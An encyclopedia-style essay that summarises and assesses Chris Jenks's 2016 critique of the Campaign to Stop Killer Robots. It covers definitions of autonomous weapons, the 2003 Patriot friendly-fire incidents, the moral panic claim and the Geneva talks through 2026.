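# Chris Jenks's "False Rubicons": a critique of the campaign to ban killer robots

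## The article, its author and the campaign it answers

*False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016), a law review article by Chris Jenks, criticises the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning weapons able to pick and attack targets on their own. Jenks, an American law professor and former US Army lawyer, argues that the campaign has made people afraid of weapons crossing a line they had already crossed by 1980, and that it cannot tell governments which of their existing weapons a ban would prohibit. He instead proposes a moratorium, which states could later lift, on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people.

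The *Pepperdine Law Review* posted Jenks's "False Rubicons" on 15 December 2016, the month governments met in Geneva to decide whether to take their own talks on killer robots further. A Rubicon is a point of no return, after the river that Julius Caesar led an army across in 49 BC. Calling it false presumably means that the people who warn against crossing it have already done so.

Jenks had spent more than twenty years in the US military, first as an infantry officer and then as a judge advocate, or military lawyer. According to *Chris Jenks*, his profile page at Southern Methodist University (SMU), he led the prosecution in the Army's first counterterrorism trial, of a soldier who had tried to help al-Qaeda. In his last post, as chief of the Army's international law branch at the Pentagon, he supervised the programme under which foreign countries asserted criminal jurisdiction over American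 service members, and he represented the Defense Department in negotiations about the status of US forces abroad. He then joined SMU's law school. He wrote about the law of drones as early as 2009, and in 2016 he published a chapter, *The Distraction of Full Autonomy*, in which he urged the diplomats to refocus on what they call critical functions.

### The Pentagon's definition

Those functions come from a definition that most people in the dispute share. On 21 November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". To select a target is to determine what to fire at, and to engage it is to fire. Navigation and take-off are not critical functions, so a drone that flies itself but fires only when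 a remote pilot commands it falls outside the definition.

The Pentagon's definition includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they can keep operating without that human. A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, machine learning or any resemblance to a robot.

In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Austin Wyatt calls this the most commonly cited definition from any state and names the campaign among the groups that started from it. Wyatt also reports the scholar Heather Roff's complaint that "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the current American text differs little from the first (it has "an operator" instead of "a human operator"), and the expert group in Geneva has now agreed on a similar definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which adds that they can engage a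 target "in a way that results in loss of life".

### *Losing Humanity* and the launch of the campaign

Two days before the directive, Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School had published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, the first of the two documents Jenks examines. *Losing Humanity* classifies robotic weapons by how much control a human has over firing. A robot with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. A robot with a human "on the loop" fires by itself, but a person can override it. A robot with a human "out of the loop" fires with no human command or override. The report calls out-of-the-loop weapons fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop.

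Their case began with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Human Rights Watch doubted that a robot could do this. It also argued that a robot has no compassion to restrain it from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, summarised the critics as making two objections. The first was that robots could never meet the law's requirements, and the second was that even if they could, nobody should give a robot the power to decide who lives and who dies. The second objection is stronger because better engineering cannot answer it.

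Human Rights Watch and Harvard cited the US military's own forecasts to show the urgency. In one, which RFE/RL quoted from their report, the military predicted that by 2030 machines would have improved so much that humans would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". Human Rights Watch and Harvard asked for a ban before the weapons arrived.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took up that demand. It launched in London on 23 April 2013 with a steering committee of nine organisations and representatives in 15 countries, according to its *Consensus*. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign. Its founding demand, reproduced in Hamer's *Stopping the deployment of "killer robots"* (2013), was a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws.

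In a letter to the American ambassador Eileen Donahoe, Human Rights Watch (2013) said the ban on fully autonomous weapons should enshrine the principle that only a human being may decide to use lethal force against a human being. The principle concerns only human targets, but the ban covers a kind of weapon whatever it fires at, so it is broader than the principle unless one reads "fully autonomous weapon" narrowly. Jenks's alternative is much closer to the principle than to the ban.

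Jenks gives a less flattering account of the campaign's origin. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, an interview piece from just after the December 2016 meeting, he traced much of the campaign to "post-drone angst" among groups unhappy with how the debate over drones had turned out. He may be partly right. Heyns also started from drones, and described autonomous weapons as further increasing the distance between those who use force and those it kills. But the origin of the campaign's concern doesn't determine whether that concern is justified.

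### The Heyns report

Heyns, a professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria, was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council. His report of 9 April 2013 is the second document that Jenks criticizes.

Heyns wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs, which he defined as robotic weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is almost exactly the Pentagon's earlier definition of autonomous weapons, and Heyns noted that the Defense Department and Human Rights Watch had both endorsed it. He added that the important element was the robot's autonomous "choice" (the quotation marks are his) of target and of whether to use lethal force. Humans would stay in what he called the "wider loop" because they would set the robot's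 goals and decide when to activate it.

He gave three main reasons for concern. First, it was uncertain how far anyone could program such weapons to comply with humanitarian and human rights law. Second, there might be no adequate way to hold anyone legally accountable for what the weapons did. Third, robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his phrase "Machines lack morality and mortality". He also feared that states would go to war more easily if they could send machines.

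The report is more even-handed than the phrase suggests. Heyns also set out the opposing view that such weapons, if properly limited, might make armed conflict more humane and save lives on all sides, so that rejecting them altogether could itself be a failure to protect life. He argued for acting early because, although little may be known of a technology's risks before it exists, vested interests may block any attempt to control it once it does. He pointed out that armed forces had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacks with them, and that such intentions tend to be abandoned once an advantage is discovered. He therefore took little comfort from governments' assurances that they had no plans to use LARs.

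He therefore asked each state to suspend the "production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of LARs" until the world had agreed on a framework for them, according to CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*. Though broad, this was still a moratorium, but commentators confused it with the campaign's ban from the start. JURIST, for example, put "ban" in its headline and "moratorium" in its text.

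The argument from timing works only if the weapons are not already in use. Heyns said in 2013 that no country was using killer robots, though several were developing them, RFE/RL reported. Yet he had written in his report that where a machine decides in nanoseconds, a supervisor's power to override it may be of little use, and that such supervised machines "effectively constitute LARs" (lethal autonomous robotics). Some missile defences in service at the time seem to fit that description. Jenks's objection starts from this discrepancy.

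### The talks in Geneva

Governments first discussed the subject in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his findings to the Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). The discussion soon moved to the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict specific types of weapon that states consider to cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or to strike civilians indiscriminately, as Jenks and Rain Liivoja explained on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2018.

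They thought it was an awkward place to address the subject. Autonomy is a general technology that may appear in any weapon, and they called the job of working out its influence on every existing or future system "massive and potentially interminable". An advocate of a ban could answer that the treaty need only cover weapons whose critical functions are autonomous. That narrows the job but leaves open how many weapons already in service fit the description.

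The talks still grew quickly. In November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states parties agreed to hold an experts' meeting the following May on what they called lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 94 countries at the third such meeting, in April 2016, including 82 of the treaty's 123 parties, and thought the turnout unusually high for an informal meeting. In December 2016 the parties agreed to formalize the talks through a Group of Governmental Experts.

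### Jenks's earlier objection to a ban

Jenks had publicly opposed a ban soon after Heyns reported. In *Skynet is already here*, a 2013 SMU news item, he called a ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted" and said it ignored human frailty. He said of the weapons, "I am not advocating their use, but I object to an outright ban."

Jenks used the word "belated" because, he said, defensive autonomous systems had existed for more than twenty years and had already killed people by mistake. His examples were American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft and a South African "robot cannon" that malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. These examples show that the weapons exist, but they are an odd choice for a critic of the campaign because they also show the sort of failure that worries campaigners.

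Jenks's more interesting charge is that the campaign ignores human frailty. Humans make poor decisions about targets, and he cited Ben Wittes of the Brookings Institution, who observed that people had carried out the killing in the Second World War, Rwanda and Cambodia without autonomous robots. Jenks thought it at least possible that in the not-too-distant future machines would distinguish combatants from civilians more accurately than humans can, and from further away, so that fewer civilians died. He gave no evidence that this was near. The possibility counts against a permanent ban, which would forbid better weapons along with worse ones, but it is a weak reason to deploy any autonomous weapon now.

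He also expected any offensive use to come gradually. He was already considering the type of target in 2013, when he suggested that an autonomous anti-submarine weapon would cause less concern because there are really no civilian submarines.

By 2016 he had moved to a partial moratorium, in effect a much narrower version of the one Heyns had proposed. This is in tension with the hope he had held out three years earlier, that machines might one day tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. That benefit would come largely from weapons that aim at people, which are the weapons he would suspend. The two positions are compatible if the moratorium lasts only until the machines are good enough, but a permanent one would give up the benefit.

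### The argument in outline

Jenks compressed the article's argument into its published abstract, and the outline here rests on that, together with his interviews and his other writing.

1. The real concern is a weapon's ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. The campaign largely accepts this. Human Rights Watch (2016), writing in the same month, defined the weapons it opposed as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". The words about meaningful control are the campaign's addition, and they might narrow the class, if anyone could agree on what they mean.

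2. Weapons have done this since 1980, and by Jenks's count more than thirty countries have used them. In a later article, Jenks (2017), in *The Gathering Swarm*, described them as largely defensive and anti-materiel, which is to say that they fire at objects such as incoming missiles.

3. The campaign cannot say which of these weapons its ban covers. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Inverse that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the ban and that governments would decide the definitions. That settles one weapon. It doesn't supply a rule for sorting the others.

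4. Alarm about the future hides this difficulty and has stalled the talks. Jenks calls the alarm a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public fear out of proportion to the threat. This premise is the most exposed of the five, because it is a claim about causes. The talks might have gone slowly with no campaign at all, and anyone who accepts the first three premises can still reject it.

5. A moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people avoids the problem. Most of the weapons in the second premise fire at objects, so states could accept the moratorium and keep them. For this to work, it has to be easier to establish what a weapon is primarily for than whether it is fully autonomous.

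## What counts as autonomous, and the weapons already in use

Jenks thinks "fully autonomous" is the wrong description to argue about. In *A Kellog-Briand Pact for the 21st Century* (2014), he complained that the call for a ban treats autonomy as all or nothing. In his view, a machine has several functions (sensing, analysing, deciding, executing), and its designers can let it perform any share of them by itself.

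### Autonomy by function

Jenks's best example comes from Mosul, where he advised an American unit in combat. The US military had an acoustic detector called Boomerang that could locate the source of a shot within a second or two and, when linked to another system, aim a gun at it. A soldier then fired the gun, though Jenks was sure the technology existed to automate that step too. Because the system sensed, analysed and aimed on its own but didn't fire on its own, asking whether the whole thing was an autonomous weapon isn't very useful.

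The self-flying drone with a human-fired weapon, which Jenks and Rain Liivoja used as an example on the ICRC blog in 2018, makes the same point more starkly. Nearly everything about it is autonomous except the one thing in dispute. A gun bolted to a ship's deck may have the opposite arrangement: it goes nowhere by itself but picks its own targets. (An ordinary remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous at all, as Jenks insisted in 2014. Inverse later reported him as counting drones among the autonomous weapons already in use, which is hard to square with that and may be the interviewer's mistake.)

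Jenks and Liivoja define machine autonomy as a machine's capacity to carry out tasks without real-time input or direction from a human operator. The definition doesn't require any minimum level of intelligence. Jenks's lecture slides, *Human Placebos & The Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, say simply "Not AI". Jenks and Liivoja also think that autonomy varies along several scales. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, had described three of them to the Geneva delegates in his *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015): how far a human can intervene, how intelligent the machine is, and which task it performs. Scharre thought the task mattered most. A toaster and a landmine are both simple automatic devices, but only the landmine raises calls for a treaty.

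Jenks also considers the people around the machine. He adopts the US Defense Department's idea that autonomy is "a capability of the larger system", which combines human and machine abilities. (Wyatt credits the phrase to Jenks, who credited the department.) People write the program, choose where to put the weapon and switch it on. The same hardware can therefore be more autonomous with one crew than with another, depending on what the crew leaves to it.

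Many people rank weapons from automatic through automated to autonomous. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) offers a workable distinction between the last two. An automated function runs through a fixed sequence of actions, while an autonomous one chooses between several actions according to what its sensors detect. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous by that test. Bode and Watts admit that the distinction is hard to uphold in practice, and Jenks and Liivoja see little practical use in sorting whole systems by complexity alone.

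The ladder is also easy to abuse. For years the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that ministers could truthfully say Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. China's 2018 definition required, among other things, that nobody be able to stop the weapon once it was running. Wyatt notes that this would exclude any weapon with a human override.

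Jenks's view that autonomy is a matter of degree has largely prevailed. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), scholars now generally accept that autonomy is a spectrum, and there is still no agreed test for calling a weapon fully autonomous. But this gives his critique only limited support. Laws can restrict things that vary by degree, as speed limits do. *Losing Humanity* had also allowed for degrees, since it counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too thin to matter. And Jenks needs a dividing line himself to say that weapons crossed it in 1980. The sensible way to draw one is to ask whether a human decides anything between a particular weapon's selecting a target and firing, in a particular mode. That question usually has a yes-or-no answer, even though autonomy in general doesn't.

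Another reason Jenks and Liivoja give for talking about functions is that the law may sometimes favour autonomy. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Jenks and Liivoja reject a narrower reading of this duty and take it to cover all military operations, not only attacks. If driverless supply vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely driven ones, a state that owned driverless vehicles would arguably have to use them. A treaty whose limits on autonomy were too loosely worded could then forbid what the Protocol required. This argument does not support letting machines choose targets, and Jenks and Liivoja themselves thought that driving and navigation had no place in the Geneva talks.

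### The dilemma

Jenks's complaint that the campaign can't say which existing weapons it would ban amounts to a dilemma. If the ban covers every weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, it covers missile defences that more than thirty militaries rely on, and few of their governments will sign it. If the ban exempts those defences, the campaign needs a criterion other than "selects and engages" to justify the exemption, because the exempt weapons also select and engage targets without further human intervention.

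Other sources support Jenks's figure of "more than thirty" nations. Scharre told delegates in 2015 that at least 30 nations had defensive systems with human-supervised autonomous modes, used to stop rockets and missiles that arrive too fast or in too great a number for human operators to handle. Using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bode and Watts count at least 89 militaries with air defence systems, though they were probably counting a broader class of weapon.

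Jenks's date of 1980 presumably refers to Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. The American military developed it during the 1970s, according to Bode and Watts. Jenks wrote that by 2014 every surface combat ship in the US Navy carried Phalanx, as did those of more than twenty allies, and that a dozen allies used the Patriot air and missile defence system.

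If anything, 1980 is too late. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood point out that the American definition also covers landmines, which are much older than Phalanx. By that definition, the Rubicon was crossed even earlier than Jenks claimed. This also suggests that the definition doesn't isolate what people find frightening, since few people picture a mine when they think of a killer robot.

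The Geneva expert group added loss of life to its definition, but that has not solved the problem either. Lundgren and Wood object that debris from an intercepted missile can fall on an inhabited area, so weapons that fire only at objects may still meet the definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes almost the same complaint as Jenks. It lists Phalanx, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and Harpy-class loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find something to attack), and says that people have often debated such autonomy as though it lay in the future.

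### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Jenks returns to the Patriot missile system more than to any other example, and an accident in Kuwait shows what the system does and what its operators do. Late on 22 March 2003 GMT (23 March in Kuwait), an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* (2004) gives enough detail to reconstruct what happened.

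1. The battery's radar tracked the Tornado as it began its descent towards its base. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.
2. The computer compared the aircraft's flight with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and had not narrowed them to the known Iraqi threat. A descending Tornado met them.
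3. The battery sent out an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. No reply came. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.
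5. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they fired.

So people launched the missile. The inquiry noted that their training taught Patriot crews to respond fast, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". Had they held fire for longer, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The inquiry did name "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it was referring to the crew's limited communications. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and didn't have the full picture of the airspace.

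This makes the Tornado an odd example for Jenks to use. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Patriot can, under defined conditions, fire without a human pulling the trigger on each shot, and that is enough to make it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But it wasn't working that way in Kuwait, where the computer misidentified the target and the humans accepted the identification. Whether the machine "selected" the Tornado depends on whether selecting means labelling something as a threat or deciding to shoot at it, which is the ambiguity Heather Roff had complained about.

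On 2 April 2003 Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). Accounts of Jenks's remarks have muddled the two incidents. In 2013 SMU quoted him as saying that one happened in each Gulf war, but his own essay the next year correctly placed both in the 2003 invasion. Inverse wrote that the Tornado was lost in Iraq and blamed a glitch. The inquiry into the Tornado's loss blamed several factors, including the loose criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing codes, the Tornado's faulty equipment and the planning of its route.

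### Exempting the defences

Mary Wareham accepted the second half of the dilemma in her reply to Jenks, exempting Patriot and leaving the definitions to governments. Leaving them to governments is fair enough, since campaigners don't negotiate treaties. But if she knows that Patriot is outside the ban, she must have some criterion in mind for what the ban covers.

The campaign could draw the line at "meaningful human control", a phrase Human Rights Watch wrote into its definition. A human fired the Patriot battery in Kuwait, but with only a minute to think, little outside information and training that taught trust in the machine. If that counts as meaningful control, a great many future weapons could meet the standard. If it doesn't, the ban may cover Patriot, contrary to what Wareham says.

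Toby Walsh, who helped to publish a 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons, had already faced a similar argument from the philosopher Jai Galliott. Walsh replied in The Conversation that it doesn't matter whether the weapons already exist. Anti-personnel mines existed before the treaty against them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the UN ban on those took effect in 1998. This is a good answer to Jenks's 2013 charge that a ban would be "belated". But it doesn't address the dilemma, which is about the difficulty of defining the weapons a ban would cover. The people who banned landmines and blinding lasers were able to define what they were banning.

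Walsh's better reply was that the letter opposed only offensive weapons, so Phalanx, a defensive weapon, was never in question. This meets the dilemma by supplying a criterion, though it may not be the right one. In the same article, Walsh cites the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, as proof that robots can already kill without human intervention. In its automatic mode, he writes, it will identify and kill targets up to four kilometres away. A fixed gun guarding a border is about as defensive as a weapon gets, so Walsh's criterion would exempt it along with Phalanx. But the SGR-A1 fires at people, and Jenks would draw the line at weapons that do.

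In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the campaign, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) offer a more promising solution. They doubt that a single standard of human control can suit every weapon, from one that attacks targets of opportunity among civilians to one that intercepts incoming rockets. They suggest that milder control might be enough for certain defensive systems and for other weapons in very limited environments. A treaty could base the conditions for milder control on Scharre's description of existing defences. These weapons protect fixed installations or vehicles with people aboard, a human supervises them, and the operators are close enough to physically disable the machine if it stops responding to their commands.

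This seems to be the best reply to Jenks, but the campaign would have to give up a comprehensive ban on a type of weapon to make it. A rule that requires more control in some circumstances and less in others regulates how armies use weapons. The campaign would also be conceding his point that autonomy comes in degrees.

### Whether long use shows that the weapons are safe

Wareham and Walsh both assume that the existing defences are acceptable, but Bode and Watts don't. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and examined five disasters: the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the destruction of three airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They found that as militaries handed more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. The operators had less to do, but the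 tasks that remained were impossibly complex. Bode and Watts call human control in some of these situations "meaningless".

They also worry that each such system in service makes a reduced human role seem a little more normal, so that armies are already setting a lower standard through practice while diplomats debate how much control to require.

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require three things of operators, besides the power to abort an attack. Operators should understand how the system makes its targeting decisions and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question its output instead of over-trusting it. The crew in Kuwait seem to have fallen short on all three, since their training had not focused on spotting false alarms, they lacked the wider picture, and they had a minute to question a system they had learned to trust. Bode and Watts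 call these conditions a "technological Rubicon" that states should not cross. They share Jenks's metaphor, but they think the line is real and that some air defence crews have already crossed it.

The five disasters they cite show how human control can fail, but not how often it does or whether people would have done better without the automation. It's also hard to see how anyone could meet the third condition with Phalanx, because a missile seconds from the ship leaves no time to question anything. But the British inquiry, which had no treaty to promote, had found much the same weaknesses in Patriot seventeen years earlier.

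Bode and Watts don't solve the dilemma, because they don't say which existing weapons a ban should cover. They want duties of control that apply to both old and new weapons. But they do weaken the reassurance Jenks draws from history. In 2014 he wrote of the "longstanding legal and effective employment of autonomous weapons", as if decades of service counted in the weapons' favour. That record shows only that states find them useful.

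In his 2017 article "The Gathering Swarm", Jenks predicted that as defences came to include swarms of machines, states would develop offensive autonomous weapons to counter them, at first where they were unlikely to hurt civilians. His slides give the order as water, then high altitude, then land. He thought their wide use in direct combat was "a matter of when, not if". This forecast is hard to square with the title "False Rubicons". Most of the weapons in service since 1980 stay beside a ship or a base and wait for something to fly at them. If the next ones will go out and look for targets, then in 2016 there was still an uncrossed line to warn people about, even if the campaign's definition didn't locate it.

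## Whether the campaign spread moral panic and stalled the talks

Jenks claims that the campaign incited a moral panic and that this panic stalled the Geneva talks. The two claims need different evidence, because a panic might have occurred without stalling the talks.

### What counts as a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a book about Britain's reaction to the mods and rockers, two youth groups that had fought at seaside resorts. According to Techdirt's *‘Lovejoy’s Law’ And Tech Moral Panics* (2023), "moral entrepreneurs" in Cohen's model want to get rid of a group of outsiders, whom he called "folk devils". The panic grows through the press, the authorities and the public, often based on distorted or false information.

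The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later gave five criteria for a moral panic. People worry about a group's behaviour (concern), treat the group as an enemy (hostility) and widely agree that the threat is real (consensus). Their fear far exceeds the danger (disproportion), and it flares up and dies down quickly (volatility).

People are concerned about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about them, and she reported the results in the openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* A majority of 55% opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, while 26% were at least somewhat in favour and 18% were unsure.

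Polls in other countries look similar. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, cite two Ipsos polls. In December 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed killer robots, and two years later more than three in five did across 28 countries. This steadiness counts against volatility, because a panic should have faded or spread in that time. The comparison is rough, since the polls don't cover the same countries.

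Hostility is also an awkward fit. Cohen's folk devils were people, whereas the campaign wants to ban a class of machines. The most natural human targets would be the engineers and soldiers who build and use them, but many of these are on the campaign's side. Sauer (2016) reported in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had signed the 2015 open letter. Carpenter found opposition concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, though that result is shaky because a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them. If ignorance were driving the fear, one would expect opposition to be concentrated among less educated and less informed people.

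### Whether the name frightens people

Jenks's own evidence is about language. According to the summary of his talk in the Oxford Law Faculty's *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, he cited the "evocative" term "killer robots" and claims in the UN and human rights reports that the weapons were "almost a reality" and would leave humans "utterly defenceless". He granted that moral panic had been "effective marketing".

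Carpenter had already tested part of this, because other critics had accused the campaign of scare tactics before Jenks did. Half of her 1,000 respondents read a question about the weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about the campaign for a ban, calling its target either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers, with any variation falling within the margin of error. Overall, 53% supported the campaign. Carpenter concluded on the blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

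The survey is good evidence against the simplest version of Jenks's charge, but with about 500 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. It also tested only a phrase in a questionnaire, which is a much weaker influence than years of headlines and film stills. But the campaign was only months old at the time, so most respondents had probably never heard of it, and it can't have caused much of the opposition the survey measured.

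The result also bears on the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something that looks almost human, which Jenks lists among his article's keywords. This unease might explain why robot soldiers alarm people and a gun on a ship's deck doesn't. But Carpenter chose the phrase "lethal robots" to make people think of soldiers rather than weapons, and it didn't raise opposition. A picture of a humanoid robot would have been a better test.

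Writing for Good Authority, Carpenter and Kevin Young described an experiment on whether films, rather than the campaign, could have frightened people. They asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, some of them featuring killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so the researchers could see whether a reminder of science fiction changed people's views. For the sample as a whole it didn't, and again the label "killer robots" had no significant effect. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. Even for them it's unclear whether the films caused the opposition, since people who seek out such films may differ in other ways. The results may also come from a fuller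 analysis of the 2013 survey, in which case they aren't independent confirmation.

Some framing does affect public opinion of autonomous weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), another researcher replied to Carpenter that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. So people's opposition depends partly on what they think the alternative is. This partly supports Jenks, because a campaign that leaves out possible military benefits will find more opposition than one that mentions them, but that effect is still far from moral panic.

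Even if the name "killer robots" doesn't frighten people, campaigners had a reason to use it. Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and observed the campaign's main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had earlier gathered from conversations with campaigners that the label was always more about engaging the media, and she thought it had worked. Jenks's phrase "effective marketing" is therefore about right, without the claim that the campaign spread panic.

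### Whether the fear exceeds the danger

Disproportion is the hardest criterion to apply, because you can't say that people fear something too much without knowing how dangerous it is. Solovyeva and Hynek, who study security at Charles University in Prague, quote an earlier group of security scholars, who wrote that judging whether something is "really" a threat would take "an objective measure of security that no security theory has yet provided".

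Instead of such a measure, Jenks offers a comparison. The defensive weapons already in service had caused little controversy, so he thinks the alarm about new ones makes no sense. But people may have a good reason for treating the two differently. Most of the older weapons fire at objects rather than people, and Jenks himself considers that difference important enough to base a moratorium on. The Patriot accidents also suggest that people may worry too little about the older weapons.

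Specific claims are easier to check than the overall level of fear. "Utterly defenceless" was an exaggeration, but "almost a reality" has held up better. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The manufacturer denies that the drone attacks without a human in the loop, and Solovyeva and Hynek point out that it's hard to tell afterwards which mode a weapon was in. By September 2026, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) had stated flatly that countries were developing and using weapons that select and attack targets themselves. PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the head of the UN and the president of the Red Cross committee have also said such weapons are "not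 part of a distant future".

Showing that the danger is real doesn't fully answer the charge of moral panic, because people can respond irrationally to a justified fear, as Reason's *Panic Attacks* observed of the period after 9/11. Some of the publicity has been lurid. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones, along with a website for the drones' fictional maker. Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* called the film "sensationalist" and said the campaign had timed it for the expert group's first meeting. The institute has also called these weapons a new class of weapon of mass destruction.

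Campaigners tried to restrain the press. Their 2013 launch statement quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey saying that killer robots were not self-willed Terminators. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has advised the campaign, says he tried to talk journalists out of using pictures from *The Terminator* and "failed miserably". But the campaign calls itself Stop Killer Robots to get journalists' attention, so it could have expected them to choose such pictures. Jenks is right that the publicity exaggerated, but the public's fear meets too few of the criteria to count as a moral panic.

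### The talks from 2014 to 2026

Three informal meetings of experts, held annually from 2014, had produced "more confusion than consensus", according to Jenks's Oxford summary. But his claim that the talks had stagnated was oddly timed, because countries decided to set up a formal expert group in the month his article appeared. Inverse counted 89 countries behind the decision, 19 of which wanted the campaign's ban, and Mary Wareham called the decision a breakthrough.

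Events in the following years fit his diagnosis better. The expert group first met in November 2017 and produced eleven guiding principles in 2019. According to Duck of Minerva, those principles were still the only international agreement on the subject when hopes of a breakthrough in 2022 came to nothing. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) describes how Russia blocked the rules of procedure at the treaty's annual meeting in November 2024, using up much of the first day. That December, the UN General Assembly ordered separate consultations in New York. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) presented this as an attempt to advance slow-moving negotiations.

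In September 2025, 42 states including France and Germany declared the expert group's draft rules ready to negotiate. The treaty's next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, by the count of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. (The parties had agreed to a short format, so this is less damning than it sounds.)

The expert group finished on 5 September 2026, when 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down but said a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

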